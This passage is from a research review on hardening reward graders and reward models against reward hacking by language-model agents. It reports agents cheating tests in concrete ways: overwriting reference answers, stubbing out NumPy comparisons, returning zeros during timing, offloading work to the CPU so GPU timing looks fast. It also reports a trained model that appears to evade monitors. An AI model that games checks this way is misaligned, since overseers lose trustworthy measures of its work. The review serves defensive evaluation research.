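Zeng and colleagues also attacked the graders with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They repeated the experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks and 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra repaired the KernelBench graders. Each arrow in the table runs from the original graders to the final ones.

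| Benchmark | Attacker | Attempts that succeeded, code visible | Tasks still broken, code visible | Attempts that succeeded, no extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% → 63.1% | 71.6% | 69.9% → 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% → 49.3% | 61.8% | 43.5% → 7.8% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% → 40.2% | 58.8% | 23.2% → 8.2% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 98.1% → 81.1% | 88.7% | 93.1% → 0% |
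| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.6% → 62.9% | 90.6% | 85.5% → 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.2% → 44.0% | 75.5% | 50.9% → 1.9% |
| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 98.9% → 74.2% | 86.5% | 90.1% → 35.1% |
| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% → 66.2% | 82.6% | 69.0% → 20.2% |
| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% → 71.8% | 86.5% | 71.2% → 27.5% |

Attack success fell in every row, although the models that made the repairs were weaker than the attackers. But when the attackers could see the code, every one of them still broke more than half of the tasks on every benchmark.

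Access to the code makes the largest difference on KernelBench. The repaired graders look almost perfect against attackers without the code, but attackers with it broke between 76% and 91% of them. Most of the protection against attackers without the code came from separation, which for KernelBench includes measuring a program's speed from outside the process that runs it. This step alone cut Sol's success without the code from 85.5% to zero.

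Which column to use depends on who will attack the grader. An agent that takes a test once usually can't see the grader. But Zeng and colleagues plan to release their repaired graders, so later attackers may have the code. An agent in training can also learn about a hidden grader from the rewards it receives.

Before the repairs, Opus broke 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without extra information. After the repairs, it failed to break 201 of these in three attempts each, but broke the other 94 again. Some of the improvement on SETA may come from graders that became too strict, because Gemini's honest success rate there fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

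*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower rates. Hardening its environments reduced the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, averaged over all models and tasks, while task success stayed at about 83%. Protecting the evaluation and restricting access to files helped most. These rates depend on both how often agents try to cheat and how easily they can, so they can't be compared directly with the success rate of a model that deliberately searches for loopholes.

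### Why known exploits flatter a repair

When an agent could not see the code, published exploits were its most successful attack on most of the original Terminal Bench graders. After separation, agents succeeded less often when given descriptions of these exploits. Opus succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the descriptions and 30.1% without them, Sol in 3.9% and 19.9%, and Gemini in 3.3% and 19.9%.

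All eight descriptions involve tampering that separation mostly blocks, such as replacing the Python interpreter, so an attacker who follows them wastes attempts. The 5.2% success rate after 15 rounds mainly reflects the defence against this kind of tampering. On KernelBench, the descriptions came from preliminary runs of the repair loop, so the loop may already have dealt with what they describe.

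Known exploits can also be the harder test. An earlier version of the loop, by Zhong and colleagues, did not begin by separating the grader. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it reduced Gemini's hacking success rate from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% with the published exploits. People had discovered those exploits, and the loop's own hacker seldom found similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues replayed the same set of attacks against every version of the KernelBench grader. The set contained 133 programs that Gemini wrote with hints about published exploits and 49 it wrote without hints. The table gives the results after the researchers relaxed two overly strict defences.

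| Version of the grader | Hinted attacks that succeeded | Unhinted attacks that succeeded | Honest programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The rise at iteration 5 shows how a grader's strictness can hide its weaknesses. Before the relaxation, that version stopped all the unhinted attacks, but it also rejected every honest program. Once it accepted honest programs again, 61% of the attacks worked.

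The zeros from iteration 8 on apply only to this fixed set of programs, which Gemini had not adapted to the new defences. The loop's hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations, so the grader had loopholes the replay did not measure.

A repair loop's stopping rule can be even more misleading. In one variant, the hacker could not read the grader and tasks did not share repairs. After two iterations the hacker found no more exploits, so the loop classified the grader as robust. In the replay, 61% of Claude Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks still worked, the same share as on the original grader.

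### One large repair or many small ones

Designers could save effort by collecting many exploits before repairing the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They attacked each separated grader up to 45 times, kept up to 15 successful attacks and gave them all to the fixer for a single repair. The table compares the results for Opus.

| Method | Honest success | Attack success, code visible | Attack success, no extra information |
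|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 96.1% | 30.1% |
| One repair, with acceptance tests | 93.8% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
| One repair, without acceptance tests | 83.0% | 72.5% | 18.6% |
| Up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 63.1% | 12.1% |

The single repair cost about $0.24 per task, compared with $1.45 for the full loop, so the last row also benefits from more computation. But two rounds of the loop had already lowered attack success with the code visible to 76.8%, better than the single repair with the same kind of acceptance tests. The single repair without those tests did better against attacks but rejected many more honest solutions.

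Attacks on the old grader can't reveal weaknesses that a repair introduces, or existing ones that become the easiest to exploit after the repair. One task asks the agent to fix a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Both methods added tests that the agent could not edit, but these tests relied on a comparison function from the NumPy library. In the loop, the next hacker replaced that function with one that does nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the hacker overwrote it, and the fixer then built the comparison directly into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each attack led to another repair.

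The single repair still used the NumPy function. Opus attacked both final graders while able to see their code, and it succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none of three against the loop's version.

The loop can also stop too soon. One KernelBench task is to write a faster program for averaging a large array along one dimension. The first exploits overwrote the stored reference answers, copied them or changed the program that produced them. After repairs blocked these exploits, the hacker submitted a program that returned correct answers during the initial checks but zeros during the speed test. The fixer then made the grader check the answers from the timed runs too. Every timed run used the same input, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer responded by giving each run a new input.

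The next three attacks failed, and the loop classified the grader as robust. Opus later found another loophole. Its program ran the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work. The grader timed only the GPU, so the program appeared extremely fast.

### Training on a repaired reward

Zeng and colleagues left training models on their repaired graders to future work. Their attackers cheated because they were instructed to, and had three independent attempts. An agent in training may make thousands of attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earns reward. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find an exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts, which an attacker with three attempts would almost certainly miss.

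McKinney and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward learned from human feedback can fail when a new policy trains on it from a different random starting point. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for this problem by training new policies on rewards repaired with Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). In epidemic control, insulin dosing and the highway merge, the newly initialised policies came close to the best possible performance.

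The researchers then continued training for longer than PBRR had during the repair. Performance held steady on the highway merge and improved in epidemic control, but eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing. With the extra training, the policy presumably learned behaviour that the repaired reward overvalues and that no comparison had covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for about as many steps as during the repair. This avoids the failure but does not remove its cause, so a more efficient learning algorithm might reach the same behaviour in fewer steps.

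These tests used three random seeds and no attacker deliberately searching for loopholes. They are still more informative than checking the repaired reward on the old comparisons, because each new policy can expose new failures.

### Second attacks on reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes an attack that the researchers repeated after each repair. The attack trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. In a first test on three large published reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

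The researchers repaired a smaller reward model by retraining it from scratch with about 1,000 of the bad answers. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked, and further rounds helped little. Language models trained on the repaired reward kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before.

The second result suggests that retraining delayed reward hacking but did not end it. Adding more than about 1,000 of the bad answers also made the final language model worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the answers were too similar. An attack that keeps producing similar answers can stop working while other weaknesses remain.

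Beigi and colleagues retrained a reward model on the answers that their Hacker had found, then trained a language model on the repaired reward. Their results give a rough idea of how much of the problem remains after repair. Reinforcement learning on the original reward had made three unwanted behaviors much more common. The table shows how much of that increase each repair removed, with ranges covering three language models.

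| Repair | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 70–75% | 78–79% | 44–46% |
| Auditor that reduces suspicious rewards | 92–95% | 89–92% | 69–76% |

Retraining removed less than half of the increase in code gaming. The new language model was not told to look for loopholes, so the remaining failures came from ordinary training.

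In a narrower test of REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang measured the retrained reward model's accuracy on four fixed kinds of altered text. These alterations did not come from REFORM's search, so the test does more than recheck the counterexamples used in the repair. But the main results do not include a new run of the search against the retrained model, so they do not show how often it would find new counterexamples. Pathmanathan and Huang state that they do not claim the model is robust to every alteration.

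### When the agent exploits the fix

Designers sometimes leave a loophole open and add a monitor that withholds reward from suspicious runs. The monitor becomes part of the reward, so its mistakes become loopholes. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on programming problems where its answer could replace the function that runs the tests. Before this training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, which is about one attempt every four training steps at 256 answers per step. The model learned to use the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on about 79% of the test problems.

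The researchers then added monitors that flagged answers, and used them in two ways. One was a penalty, which removed the reward for passing the tests from any flagged answer. The other was screening, which left flagged answers out of training. They ran each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero with the penalty and at 0.9% with screening. When the researchers made this monitor wrong 10% of the time, the penalty failed in one run, and the average hacking rate was 15%. When a language model judged the answers instead, screening failed in two of three runs. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40–60%, so a single successful run would have been poor evidence that a monitor works.

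The rewards explain why a few missed hacks can be enough. An answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. A flagged hack kept only the 0.5. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of hacks and the model can solve a problem honestly with probability $h$, the average rewards are

$$\text{hacking: } 0.5 + 3m, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3h$$

Hacking therefore earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of solving a problem is lower than the monitor's chance of missing a hack. At $m = 0.1$, a hack earns 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5. If the designers gave flagged answers −0.5, a hack would earn −0.1 on average, but the larger penalty would also do more damage whenever the monitor flagged an honest answer.

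The model may also have learned to avoid detection. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, but it changed little in the other runs. In one run, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judging model was much less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to tell whether the model was evading the monitor or its answers had just become less like those the monitor handled well.

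A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time, but with the penalty it prevented hacking in all three runs. The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse, so accuracy alone did not determine the outcome. A test on a fixed set of answers would have ranked the simulated monitor higher.

### Estimating the loopholes that remain

A success rate includes only the loopholes that an attacker found. Designers also want to know how many the attacker missed, which they can estimate in several ways.

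The simplest test of a repaired reward is to compare the loop's own hacker with an attacker that took no part in the repair. On the KernelBench averaging task, Opus found a loophole even though the loop's hacker had failed to find one three times in a row. If an outside attacker often breaks graders that the loop's hacker could not, the loop needs a better hacker or more attempts per round.

An attacker can miss a loophole by chance, so the number of attempts matters. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a loophole, three attempts will all miss it about 51% of the time (0.8³). Even when three attempts on a task all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Designers can estimate what more attempts would find by plotting the share of tasks broken against the number of attempts and checking whether the curve is levelling off.

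With the code visible, Opus broke 63.1% of the tasks with the final Terminal Bench graders after one attempt, on average, and 71.6% after three. A common statistical model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Fitted to these two points, it predicts that Opus would break about 78% of the tasks with ten attempts and 86% with 100. Other models could fit the same points and predict different values, so only running more attempts can show the actual rates. An attacker that learned from its failures would probably do better than one making independent attempts.

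Designers can also sort the successful attacks into kinds and count how many kinds have appeared only once. If there are $f_1$ of these among $n$ successful attacks, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next success is of a new kind is

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose attackers break one version of a grader 40 times. Twenty-five attacks interfere with the timing, 10 reuse stored answers, and the other five each use a different method. The estimate is 5/40, or 12.5%. If all 40 attacks had interfered with the timing, the estimate would be zero, and the designers could repair that fault before spending more on the search.

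All the attacks must target the same version, because a repair changes which loopholes are easiest to find. The result also depends on how finely people divide attacks into kinds. In the averaging task, returning zeros and reusing an old answer both exploit the difference between checking and timing, but each needed its own repair.

With two attackers, the overlap between their discoveries gives an estimate of the total. If one finds $n_1$ kinds of loophole, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ kinds appear in both lists, the total is about

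$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one attacker finds 12 kinds of loophole, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one kind remains. This assumes that the attackers search independently and that neither finds some loopholes more easily than others. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Zhong and colleagues point out that models of the same generation have similar training data and probably produce similar attacks. Attackers from different developers, or people working alongside models, would give a better estimate, though it would still leave out any loophole that none of them could find.
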